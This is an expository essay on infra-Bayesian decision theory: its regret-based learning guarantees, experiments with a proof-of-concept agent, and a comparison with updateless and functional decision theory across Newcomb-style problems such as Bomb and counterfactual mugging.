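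A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards change continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In *Death in Damascus*, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. Escaping is worth 10 and meeting Death is worth 0. If the agent stays with probability *x*, staying yields 10(1 − *x*) and fleeing yields 10*x*. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which averages 5. A common kind of learner takes the act with the highest estimated reward except when it explores, so it never mixes evenly and can't converge. With 10% exploration it averages only 1.8, and its average falls towards zero as it explores less.

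Other learners do better. A *softmax* learner chooses acts with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimated values, and it favors the highest-valued act more strongly as a parameter called the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5. The best policy, which is the only ratifiable one, flees with probability 2/3. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, the learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

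But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts where a slowly cooling softmax learner provably never converges, because it moves away from choosing the acts with equal probability whenever it gets close to doing so. They also simulated a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10, against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities. The learners kept cycling between the acts, some with longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues conjecture that such learners never converge in this game, but have not proved it.

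Kosoy says that an ordinary reinforcement learner succeeds in repeated Newcomb's problem, which seems to contradict these results. The difference is in what the predictor forecasts. If it forecasts the act, one-boxing goes with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one, so any learner can learn which pays more. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary decision process. Learners can fail when rewards depend on something that a comparison of acts leaves out. In the two-light game, where the box under each light depends on the forecast for the other, a learner that keeps separate estimates for each light ends up two-boxing under both.

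### Trying out whole policies

A learner can avoid this by estimating the value of each policy. The problem is then a *bandit*, in which the agent repeatedly picks from a list of options, called arms, and sees only the reward from its pick. In an *adversarial* bandit, the rewards may change every round in response to the past. Even then, algorithms such as Exp3 ensure that regret against the best single arm grows roughly as √(*KT*) for *K* arms over *T* rounds.

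Kosoy uses this to show that a finite list of hypotheses, each a set of environments, is learnable when nothing carries over between episodes. For each hypothesis, the agent treats the policy with the best worst case as an arm. If a hypothesis with guaranteed value *V* is true, its policy would have averaged at least *V* in every episode, whatever the adversary did. An algorithm that does nearly as well as the best arm therefore averages nearly *V*.

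However, regret grows with the square root of the number of hypotheses, so 10,000 hypotheses produce ten times as much regret as 100. Learning this way is the blind trial and error that Kosoy considers irrelevant.

Exp3's guarantee can also push an agent that faces a predictor into a bad policy. Exp3 chooses its arm at random, and the result depends on whether the predictor foresees the draw. In the earlier example with boxes worth 5 and 10, if the predictor knows which arm the agent will draw, one-boxing yields 10 and two-boxing yields 5, so the agent learns to one-box. If the predictor knows only the probabilities, two-boxing yields 5 more whatever the box contains, so always two-boxing is the best arm in hindsight. An agent that one-boxes with probability *x* then has a regret of 5*x* in that round. To keep its average regret low, it must let *x* approach zero, and its average reward then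 approaches 5.

The infra-Bayesian restriction to deterministic policies excludes this second case, because a predictor that knows a deterministic policy also knows the act. Adversarial bandit algorithms generally have to randomise, so they don't fit that restriction. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm does not randomise, but picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. The agent then does well unless the estimate is wrong, in which case it learns something.

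### Faster rates

Kosoy adapted UCB to credal sets in the thesis on imprecise bandits, where an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's credal set each round. The agent knows a class of hypotheses about which credal set each arm has, and linear equations relate the hypotheses to the distributions they allow. Regret over *T* rounds then grows as √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on that rate in general, because regret can reach √(*KT*)/10 even in a classical bandit with *K* arms and no adversary.

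Tian and colleagues had earlier studied robust Markov decision processes, which have states. The current state and the agent's act determine a set of distributions over the next state and reward, and the adversary picks one of them. Their regret bound grows as *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of episodes. At that rate, cutting average regret by a factor of ten takes 1,000 times as many episodes.

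Appel and Kosoy cover both settings with a more general theory, which extends the *decision-estimation coefficient* that Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. Consider the hypotheses so close to the agent's current belief that its next act would hardly help to tell them apart. The coefficient measures how much reward the agent may lose by not knowing which of them is true, even if it chooses its act as well as possible. When the coefficient is small, the agent can always either earn nearly the guaranteed value or learn something useful.

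The beliefs come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has one bettor, which makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts are inconsistent with it. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never grows, so no bettor can profit forever. This limits how long the forecasts can remain wrong.

One extra bettor, the pessimistic one, profits when the market overestimates rewards and so corrects the error. Suppose a true hypothesis says that an arm pays at least 0.7, the arm actually pays 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the bettor for that hypothesis does not bet against it. Without the pessimistic bettor, the agent would keep choosing the arm for a reward it never gets.

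Let β limit the total inaccuracy of the forecasts, let α limit the total overestimate of rewards, and let δ be the probability that either limit fails. With ε = √(β/*T*), regret is at most:

2*T* × (coefficient at ε) + α + 2*T*δ

For a list of *N* hypotheses, β is at most ln(2*N*/δ), and α grows as √*T*. Increasing *N* from 100 to 10,000 therefore adds only about 4.6 to the bound on β, though a longer list can also raise the coefficient.

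If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows roughly as √*T*. If it shrinks in proportion to √ε, the upper bound on regret is about *T*^(3/4). If it shrinks more slowly than any power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below *T*^*c* for any fixed *c* < 1. The upper and lower bounds do not match (in the √ε case the lower bound is only about *T*^(1/2)), but they separate most learnable classes from unlearnable ones.

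The table compares the resulting rates with the earlier ones, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. *Z* is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, *W* is the dimension of the linear constraints, and *G* depends on the geometry of the sets. *S*, *A* and *H* are the numbers of states, acts and steps per episode.

| Setting | Earlier bound | 2025 bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear bandits with credal sets | *Z*² × *G* × √(*WT*) | *Z* × *G* × √(*WT*) |
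| Robust Markov decision processes | *H*² × (*SAT*²)^(1/3) | *H* × √(*S*³*AT*) |

The improvement in the second row may appear only after many episodes. One factor of *H* in the earlier bound comes from a different scale for rewards. Without that factor, the new bound is smaller only when *T* exceeds *S*⁷ × *A*, which is 20 million episodes for 10 states and 2 acts. The new algorithm is also too slow to be practical, and it is not known whether a fast one can achieve a √*T* rate.

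### Which of these results cover predictors

The general theorem can cover problems with predictors. Its "act" can be a complete policy for an episode, and its "observation" can be everything that happens in the episode. A hypothesis may then assign any set of distributions to each policy. This can express even the full-box game with a perfect predictor, as long as the predictor forecasts the policy that the agent actually uses in that episode. But the theorem gives a useful rate only if the coefficient is small, and Appel and Kosoy calculate the coefficient for only two settings, neither of which is a Newcombian problem.

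The bound for robust Markov decision processes doesn't transfer directly, because it assumes the agent sees the state. When a set of environments represents a predictor, the state includes the forecast, which the agent can't see. A fast √*T* algorithm exists for a related class of two-player games, but it requires the player to observe the opponent's moves, which here would mean being told the forecast.

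Before the thesis appeared, Kosoy wrote that counterfactual mugging requires hypotheses with hidden states, and that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for them, though one very likely exists. The theorem on pseudocausal problems describes what a patient agent can achieve in the long run, but not how quickly it can learn to do so.

### Tests with a working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. As a check, they gave it a single ordinary prior and compared it with a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandit problems. The two agents behaved identically, as the theory requires.

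The next test uses the two options from the regret example. Because the infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second, it can fall at most 0.3 a round behind the better option. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first option is better can fall 0.5 behind, but one with a uniform prior does no worse than the infra-Bayesian agent.

In Newcomb's problem with prizes of $10 and $1, the agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at the break-even predictor accuracy of 0.55. Its average rewards over 1,000 episodes matched the best possible. But the program already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so in the paper's words, "there is nothing to be learned". The agent calculated its expected payoff for each of a range of one-boxing probabilities, against a predictor that reads the policy, and picked the probability with the highest payoff. Each policy had only one possible environment,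 so its worst case was the same as its expected value. Any program that maximised expected payoff over policies would have done the same.

Aryal and colleagues say that their agent one-boxes for the right reason and EDT for the wrong one, but this experiment can't show that, because both take one box. They report that the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus. Value-based learners can fail there, but they have to learn the values that this agent receives in advance.

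Their last experiment does involve learning. One arm of a bandit gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is the 0.7 arm, but not to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign probabilities to both. All the agents in the table choose the arm that currently looks best.

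| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Such a pull is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, 9.6 less than a pull of the other arm, so the figures imply that the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once and the misinformed Bayesian about 63 times. A Bayesian with an accurate prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, so the latter's advantage in risky worlds comes entirely from the other Bayesian's mistaken prior. Thompson sampling,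 which adds random exploration, barely helped the misinformed Bayesian, whose median regret was still 595.2.

In a safe world, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing it in 99 of the 100 rounds. The agent seems to learn which arm gives the higher reward and then avoid it, because that arm would be the trap in a risky world.

The Bayesian with a 1% prior appears in both halves of the table, so we can roughly estimate when caution is worthwhile. If the medians represent typical losses, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than this Bayesian when the probability of a risky world is above about 6%. That is a reasonable trade for a designer who distrusts the prior, but if the world is almost certainly safe, the agent gives up a lot for protection it is unlikely to need.

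Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. This doesn't conflict with the √*T* bounds, because Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the true world. An agent that treats "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses could eventually learn which is true, but 100 rounds are too few. Even 300 pulls without a catastrophe would have about a 5% chance of occurring in a risky world.

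The trap does not respond to the agent's policy, so this test does not involve a predictor. The experiments therefore include a predictor and learning only separately, whereas Kosoy's argument is about the two combined.

### Whether the guarantees improve on the classical ones

A classical regret bound does not cover environments outside the agent's list. Matolcsi shows how bad the results can be. Suppose act X has a loss of 0 and act Y a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes. The agent's list contains only bandits, in which each observation depends on the latest act alone. The agent follows a strange policy of playing Y while its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and playing X forever after the first deviation.

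In any bandit on the list, this pattern soon breaks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's regret is at most about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1. By the classical standard, the policy has learned the whole list. But if the observations keep alternating, the policy loses 1 in every round. A longer list doesn't remove the problem, because the policy can react the same way to some other pattern that is unlikely under every hypothesis on the list.

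Choosing the policy that is exactly best under a prior doesn't fully solve the problem either. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the agent's observations spell out a promise in Morse code: a large reward later if it keeps playing the act that lowers its immediate reward. The promise proves false, and a new one follows. Under some priors, the agent keeps complying for a substantial fraction of its life.

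Sets of environments solve the case of the alternating observations, because the agent can include the hypothesis that anything may happen. X has a loss of 0 in every environment, so playing X guarantees an average loss of 0 under this hypothesis. An agent with low regret against the hypothesis therefore has to stop playing Y, whichever environment it is in.

The improvement disappears when the agent's losses also depend on things it can't control. Suppose that act *a* adds no loss and act *b* adds a loss of 0.1, and that each round the agent also loses 1 if it observes *q* and nothing if it observes *p*. If anything may happen, the worst case is *q* in every round, so no policy can guarantee an average loss below 1. A policy that plays *b* after each round with *p*, and *a* otherwise, still guarantees a patient agent an average loss of at most 1. Each time *p* appears, the agent does 1 better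 than in the worst case, so it can lose an extra 0.1 and stay within the bound. If *p* appears in every round, this policy needlessly loses 0.1 in every round after the first.

Matolcsi compares this to an agent that has learned not to touch a hot stove after burning its hand many times. The guarantee doesn't rule out the agent touching the stove again after some unexplained good luck elsewhere. Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees proved so far are fairly weak, though the theory may still be a step towards better ones.

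Kosoy accepts that the bound permits this behaviour but doubts that a natural algorithm would show it. An algorithm like UCB picks a plausible hypothesis and follows the policy that is best under it, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. Matolcsi still considers the problem real, though perhaps unavoidable. Kosoy also suspects it may be unavoidable, because an agent with a rich enough list of hypotheses can never entirely rule out that touching the stove has some hidden benefit.

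Kosoy looked for a stronger requirement that would forbid such waste. A natural candidate is to add the hypothesis that the environment ignores the agent's actions. Under that hypothesis, the agent should always play *a*. Kosoy guessed that this could work if the agent could randomise without the adversary ever observing it. But an adversary that can't observe the agent's randomness can't represent a predictor that foresees it, so hiding the randomness would exclude at least some of the Newcombian problems that the theory was meant to handle.

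## Comparison with updateless and functional decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) were designed for the same problems as infra-Bayesian decision theory (IBDT), but they use ordinary probabilities instead of sets of environments and the worst-case rule. Both treat a choice as the output of a computation. A predictor may run or model the same computation, so the agent assumes that the forecast varies with its choice.

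### Updateless decision theory

Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Five months later Wei Dai published a theory that pays the mugger. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), the agent is a program *S* that receives one input, a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. It starts with three things:

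- a list of programs that might describe the world, some of which run *S* as a subroutine
- preferences about how those programs run, which in simple cases are a probability for each program and a utility for each way it could run
- a "mathematical intuition", a routine that estimates how the programs would run if *S* returned a given output on the input it has received

The agent varies its output and returns the one with the highest expected utility.

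An updateless agent never rules out a possibility because of an observation. In counterfactual mugging, the world program flips a coin. On heads it runs the agent's program *S* with the input "heads", and on tails it runs the predictor's code, which forecasts what *S* returns for "heads". After seeing heads, the agent still counts both branches. It pays if its mathematical intuition implies that returning "pay" makes a forecast of "pay" sufficiently more likely.

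Evidence still matters, because *S* can return different outputs for different inputs. In Dai's example, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the ball will be red. A Bayesian would state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn, and this is also the best output for *S*.

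Dai's first version chooses an output for one input at a time, and this can fail when the outputs have to fit together. For example, suppose one copy of the agent sees a red light and another sees a green light, and they get a reward only if they press different buttons. The best button under red depends on the output for green, which in turn depends on the output for red. Dai later changed the theory to choose all the outputs at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for the later version:

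EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

Here *f* is a policy, a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. *E* is a way the programs could run, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*, and *U*(*E*) is the utility of *E*. The sum is over every *E*. In this later version, the agent chooses the policy that has the highest expected utility under the prior before it looks at its input, then returns the output that the policy prescribes for that input.

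### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe CDT, EDT and FDT as three ways to fill in one formula. The expected utility of an act *a* after observations *x* is:

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × *U*(*o*)

The arrow stands for "if the agent did *a*, the outcome would be *o*", and the sum is over all outcomes. In EDT, it is interpreted as a conditional probability, and in CDT, as the result of an intervention on the act. In FDT, it is interpreted as the result of changing the output of the agent's decision function, along with everything that *subjunctively depends* on that output.

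Two systems subjunctively depend on a function if both compute it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure the other does too, although neither affects the other. A chance match, such as both calculators being pink, doesn't count. If a predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, its forecast depends on that function in the same way. An imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it, so at 99% accuracy an FDT agent compares a box 99% likely to be full with one 99% likely to be empty.

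The *smoking lesion* problem shows how FDT differs from EDT. An agent enjoys smoking, and a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. An EDT agent abstains because smoking is evidence of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion doesn't compute or model its decision, so it treats its risk of cancer as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by arguing that a CDT agent would bind itself to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast, but would refuse to bind itself not to smoke.

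Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that varies whole policies, which makes it very close to Dai's later version of UDT. Abram Demski, who has worked on both theories, describes FDT as an umbrella term and UDT as the more concrete example. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, with new counterexamples to CDT and EDT.

### If a fixed computation had a different output

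A program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent's decision function returns "one box", a world in which it returns "both boxes" is as impossible as a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. FDT nevertheless requires the agent to work out what would happen in that world. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such *logical counterfactuals* the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. UDT has the same gap, because Dai's "mathematical intuition" stands in for a method that nobody has supplied.

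In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz explains why it is difficult for an agent to suppose that FDT recommends two-boxing when it in fact recommends one-boxing. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the false assumption. Since everything follows from a contradiction, an agent reasoning this way would conclude that the opaque box would be both empty and full. If the agent supposes that FDT two-boxes but stays certain of elementary arithmetic, its probabilities are incoherent, because arithmetic entails that FDT one-boxes. It is also unclear whether the agent should hold FDT's outputs in other problems fixed.

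The agent can't avoid the original problem by imagining that it uses a different decision function. The predictor forecast the behavior of the function the agent actually has, so the agent would still have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. The comparison helps up to a point, because an agent still deliberating doesn't know its own output and can assign probabilities to the possibilities, as a mathematician can with an open conjecture. But Demski notes that logical induction, the best method for assigning such probabilities, has so far yielded only a kind of conditional probability, so an agent that uses it behaves more like an EDT agent than an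 FDT agent should.

Demski thinks the difficulty is serious but doubts that any theory avoids it. For example, CDT takes the causal structure of a problem as given and doesn't explain how the agent learned it.

Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one, "I am the kind of agent who chooses *a* in this problem". Such agents are possible, so the supposition involves no contradiction. Similarly, in IBDT a hypothesis assigns a set of possible results to each policy, and the agent treats its policy as open. Kosoy thinks counterfactuals can be basic from the agent's own point of view, as if it believed it had free will. The question of what would happen under another policy then becomes the question of which hypothesis is true. Experience can help answer it, but only for policies the agent tries.

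### What infra-Bayesian decision theory changes

Dai's UDT agent has one prior over programs, and the FDT agent has one probability distribution over the world, so both need a probability for every possibility that affects their choice. An IBDT agent can weight its hypotheses without weighting the environments within each one, so it can leave open how the predictor works.

IBDT takes the worst case over the members of each set, whereas the other two theories take an average. This makes no difference when the agent knows the error rate and has a high enough chance of contradicting a wrong forecast, but it can matter when the agent knows only a range for the error rate.

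The theories also differ in how much is missing before a learner could run them. Dai lists two major open problems: how to handle uncertainty about mathematics and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the question of how an agent finds out what depends on its decision function. IBDT has an explicit learning criterion, regret, but still lacks an algorithm with a good regret bound for hidden forecasts. Demski points out that UDT is well defined for a single player in a game with a known tree of moves and chances. In that setting, it selects the strategy with the highest expected utility at the start of the game.

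The table compares the theories' recommendations. The entry for IBDT in the smoking lesion problem is my own. If the agent's hypothesis is that its policy does not affect its risk of cancer, the risk adds the same expected loss to both policies, so the agent smokes.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | UDT and FDT | IBDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | both boxes | one box | one box | one box |
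| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke | smoke |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |
| Empty-box game, on seeing an empty box | both boxes | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Full-box game, perfect predictor, on seeing a full box | both boxes | both boxes | one box | no preference |
| Full-box game, 1% error, many rounds | both boxes | both boxes | one box | one box |
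| Parfit's hitchhiker, 99% accuracy | refuse | refuse | pay | pay, but may prefer to walk if it can |
| Boxes of $10 and $1, accuracy from 0.4 to 0.9 | both boxes | one box | one box | toss a coin |

The EDT entries for transparent boxes assume that the predictor has a tiny chance of error, because some conditional probabilities would otherwise be undefined. In the last row, EDT, UDT and FDT use a uniform prior over the predictor's accuracy, while the IBDT agent's only hypothesis is the whole range.

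IBDT agrees with UDT and FDT in the first five rows. It differs from them in the full-box and hitchhiker problems because the agent has too little chance of contradicting a wrong forecast, so the set of environments misrepresents the predictor. In the last row, the set is accurate, but the theories have different rules for acting under uncertainty.

### Choosing by what a prediction implies

Modal UDT replaces mathematical intuition with proofs. The agent tries to prove statements of the form "if I take this act, I get at least this much" and takes the act with the highest guarantee it can prove. The name comes from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, which the theory uses to describe what is provable. The agent takes only one act, but as long as it can't prove which one, each act remains possible in the relevant sense.

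Kosoy found that an IBDT agent making a single choice follows a rule of the same form. Start with the agent's belief about the unknown state of the world, and add a perfect predictor whose forecast could be anything. A wrong forecast gives the maximal reward of 1. For each act *a* and each number *u*, ask whether this holds:

belief and "the predictor forecasts *a*" together imply "if the forecast is accurate, the expected reward is at least *u*"

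The agent chooses the act for which this holds with the highest *u*. When beliefs are sets of probability distributions, "and" means the overlap of two sets, and "imply" means that one set lies inside another. Kosoy checked the result only for ordinary sets of distributions but expects it to hold more generally.

In the game with boxes of $10 and $1, suppose the real predictor's accuracy is between 0.6 and 0.9. Kosoy's construction adds a second, perfect predictor that forecasts the agent's act. If it forecasts one-boxing, the agent's expected payoff is at least $6 under every remaining distribution, compared with at least $2 if it forecasts two-boxing. The agent therefore takes one box if one-boxing and two-boxing are its only options.

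The analogy extends to the problem Appel pointed out in modal decision theory, where an agent that can prove it won't take some act can also prove that the act would bring the highest possible reward. In IBDT the same thing happens if no distribution in the set allows a forecast of that act, because the overlap is then empty and an empty set lies inside every other set. Kosoy's construction prevents this by leaving the forecast completely open.

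### A visible bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) presents the best-known counterexample to FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it burns to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if it predicted that the agent would take Right. Otherwise it put nothing in Left. It errs once in 10²⁴ times, and it wrote in a note that it had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

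CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for Right, while UDT and FDT recommend Left because they compare policies from before the predictor acted. Suppose the agent trades small risks of burning for money at a rate that values its death at $10 million. A policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb kills the agent once in 10²⁴ times, at an expected cost of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. A policy of taking Right instead almost always costs $100. Left is the better policy unless the agent values its death at more than about 10²⁶ dollars.

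The following derivation for IBDT is my own. Let the loss be 1 for burning, 0.00001 for paying $100 and 0 for losing nothing. If Left is empty, both policies take Left and lose nothing. As before, a branch vanishes only if the agent departs from the policy the environment was built for, not if the predictor errs.

| Agent's policy on seeing a bomb | Environment built for Left | Environment built for Right | Worst case |
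| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take Left | 10⁻²⁴ | 0 | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right | 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

An IBDT agent therefore plans to take Left before it sees the boxes, and seeing the bomb doesn't change this plan. The observation rules out the branch with no bomb, where the agent loses nothing under either policy, so every offset is 0. The update keeps the small probability of having reached the bomb, and the losses in the table stay the same before rescaling. An agent that applied Bayes' rule to each environment separately would face a worst-case loss of 1 for Left and 0.00001 for Right, and would take Right.

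IBDT therefore shares the verdict that MacAskill finds absurd. Bomb resembles the empty-box game, where IBDT also follows the best policy in a single round.

MacAskill argues that taking Left violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent certain of what each option will bring should take the best one. Demski answers that a policy of taking Left is the better bet by odds of a trillion trillion to one. On this view, the agent who sees the bomb is like a gambler who complains about a good bet after losing it. A decision problem should also specify how agents get into it, and as Bomb is described, agents who would take Left almost never end up facing the bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) likewise defends FDT by stressing that the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure.

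I don't think the comparison with a gambler is enough. A gambler who has lost can't take back the bet, but the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live. Demski's argument shows that it is good to *be* an agent who would take Left. That makes taking Left rational only if a rational agent must carry out the policy it would have chosen in advance, which MacAskill denies.

UDT's recommendation also depends on what the simulated agent saw, which Dai asks about in the comments on MacAskill's critique. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, an agent that takes Left only when it is empty gets that box for free almost every time. A visible bomb then means the predictor made a mistake, and even UDT recommends Right. The conflict arises only if the simulated agent saw a bomb.

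### Whether a learner would still trust the predictor

Bomb assumes that the agent knows the predictor's error rate, but a learner would have rival hypotheses. One might be that the bomb could be in Left whatever the agent's policy, with no probability attached. The worst case for either policy is then that the bomb is in Left. If this hypothesis has weight *w*, taking Left has a total loss of about *w* and taking Right has a total loss of about 0.00001. The agent therefore plans to take Right if *w* is more than about 0.00001.

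That is very little doubt to have about a story involving a dead predictor and a note. UDT and FDT agents would also switch to Right if they gave the same weight to the hypothesis that the bomb is there regardless. The verdict that makes these theories look absurd requires a degree of trust that a real agent could hardly have.

A track record could not establish the stated error rate, because that would take more than 10²⁴ forecasts. A predictor making one every microsecond since the Big Bang would have made fewer than half that many. Much less evidence could still make Left the better policy. By Laplace's rule, the estimated chance of error after *n* correct forecasts is 1/(*n* + 2), so Left has the lower expected cost after about 100,000 correct forecasts. Those forecasts would have to be about agents like this one who saw a bomb.

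But doubt about the predictor doesn't always stop the agent from taking Left. If *w* is only one in a billion, the agent plans to take Left. Given that it will do so, seeing the bomb makes the odds about 10¹⁵ to 1 in favor of the rival hypothesis. The agent no longer believes in the predictor, but it still takes Left because the infra-Bayesian update preserves the ranking of policies from before the observation.

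In Bomb, IBDT's formal rule recommends Left if the agent initially gave enough weight to the hypothesis that the predictor is perfect. This fits badly with Kosoy's defence of IBDT in the full-box game, which was that an agent should stop acting on a hypothesis once an observation has ruled it out. If the predictor were perfect, an agent disposed to take Left could never see the bomb, so by Kosoy's reasoning, one that did see it should drop the hypothesis and pay $100.

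The learning guarantees don't apply to Bomb because they exclude traps, and burning to death is a trap. An agent can't take Left repeatedly to find out how often the predictor errs. IBDT's recommendation for Bomb therefore lacks the usual supporting argument from long-run performance.

### Other objections to functional decision theory

Schwarz raises the same complaint with lower stakes. A blackmailer will reveal a ruinous secret unless the agent pays $1. The blackmailer is an extremely good but fallible judge of who will pay, and the agent knows it will never face a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz calls this insane, since the agent is already being blackmailed. The problem has the same structure as Bomb, so IBDT also recommends refusing if the blackmailer is reliable enough.

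Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. Among agents who see two full transparent boxes, those who follow CDT leave with $1,001,000 and those who follow FDT leave with $1,000,000. FDT agents come out ahead only if the comparison includes how often each kind of agent sees a full box. One can compare agents after the same observation or from the same starting point, and each camp accuses the other of choosing the comparison that suits its theory. (The sides also disagree about which problems are fair.)

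FDT can also make an agent worse off because of what other people decided. In Schwarz's example, an agent is deciding whether to have children. Having them would make it miserable, but it would rather live miserably than never have existed. Its father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the agent would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and has a better life. This seems to me a real disadvantage for the individual who follows FDT, but the CDT agent benefits from having a father who followed FDT, since a father who followed CDT would have stayed childless too.

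MacAskill adds that FDT fails to one-box in most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor looks only at nationality. Because the predictor doesn't run or model the agent's decision function, FDT seems to recommend two-boxing. Demski accepts that two-boxing may be right here, though whatever makes Scots one-box might also create a weak logical link between the agent's choice and theirs. IBDT doesn't require classifying this link. If the agent's policy doesn't change its chance of a full box, taking both boxes is better under a hypothesis that describes the game correctly.

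There is also no sharp line between a predictor and a mere correlation. MacAskill imagines a physical process that gradually becomes more like an agent making forecasts. At some point FDT must switch from recommending two-boxing to recommending one-boxing, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Demski replies that every theory of expected utility switches acts when the expected utility of one overtakes that of another. This reply works if dependence comes in degrees, as it does in a Newcombian problem, where what matters is how much the agent's policy changes the chance of a full box. The reply works less well if applying FDT requires deciding whether two systems compute the same function, which looks like a yes-or-no question.

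MacAskill doubts that this question has an answer. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign has the opposite meaning there, and different functions if it has the same meaning. Nothing in the machine itself determines which meaning is correct. Demski thinks we need facts about which computation a system performs anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. IBDT doesn't need them for the problems in the table, because its hypotheses are about how observations depend on the agent's policy.

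### Acts and commitments

Much of this dispute may come from the two sides evaluating different things. MacAskill proposes applying CDT separately to acts, dispositions and rules. Defecting against a partner can then be the right act even if the right disposition is to cooperate. On this view, FDT is a theory of which decision procedure to have, while CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right, so FDT isn't a direct rival to either.

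Before FDT, some defenders of standard decision theory held that a decision rule is not flawed merely because it leads agents to disaster when they cannot bind themselves in advance, provided it does so only in those cases. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates and should be rejected.

A proposal from July 2026 goes further than MacAskill's and treats FDT as a theory of commitment. An agent commits, as early as it can, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. It then takes Left in Bomb out of loyalty to its past self, so nobody has to claim that burning to death is rational. I find this a clearer account of what UDT and FDT do, and it also fits IBDT, since the infra-Bayesian update is meant to keep an agent to its plan. But it moves the disagreement rather than ending it, because the agent still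 has to decide whether to honour the commitment once it sees the bomb, and an agent that never made the commitment has no promise to keep.

### Dai's doubts about updatelessness

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. Dai suggests that FDT might have interested more academic philosophers if its supporters had presented this line of work as a source of new puzzles.

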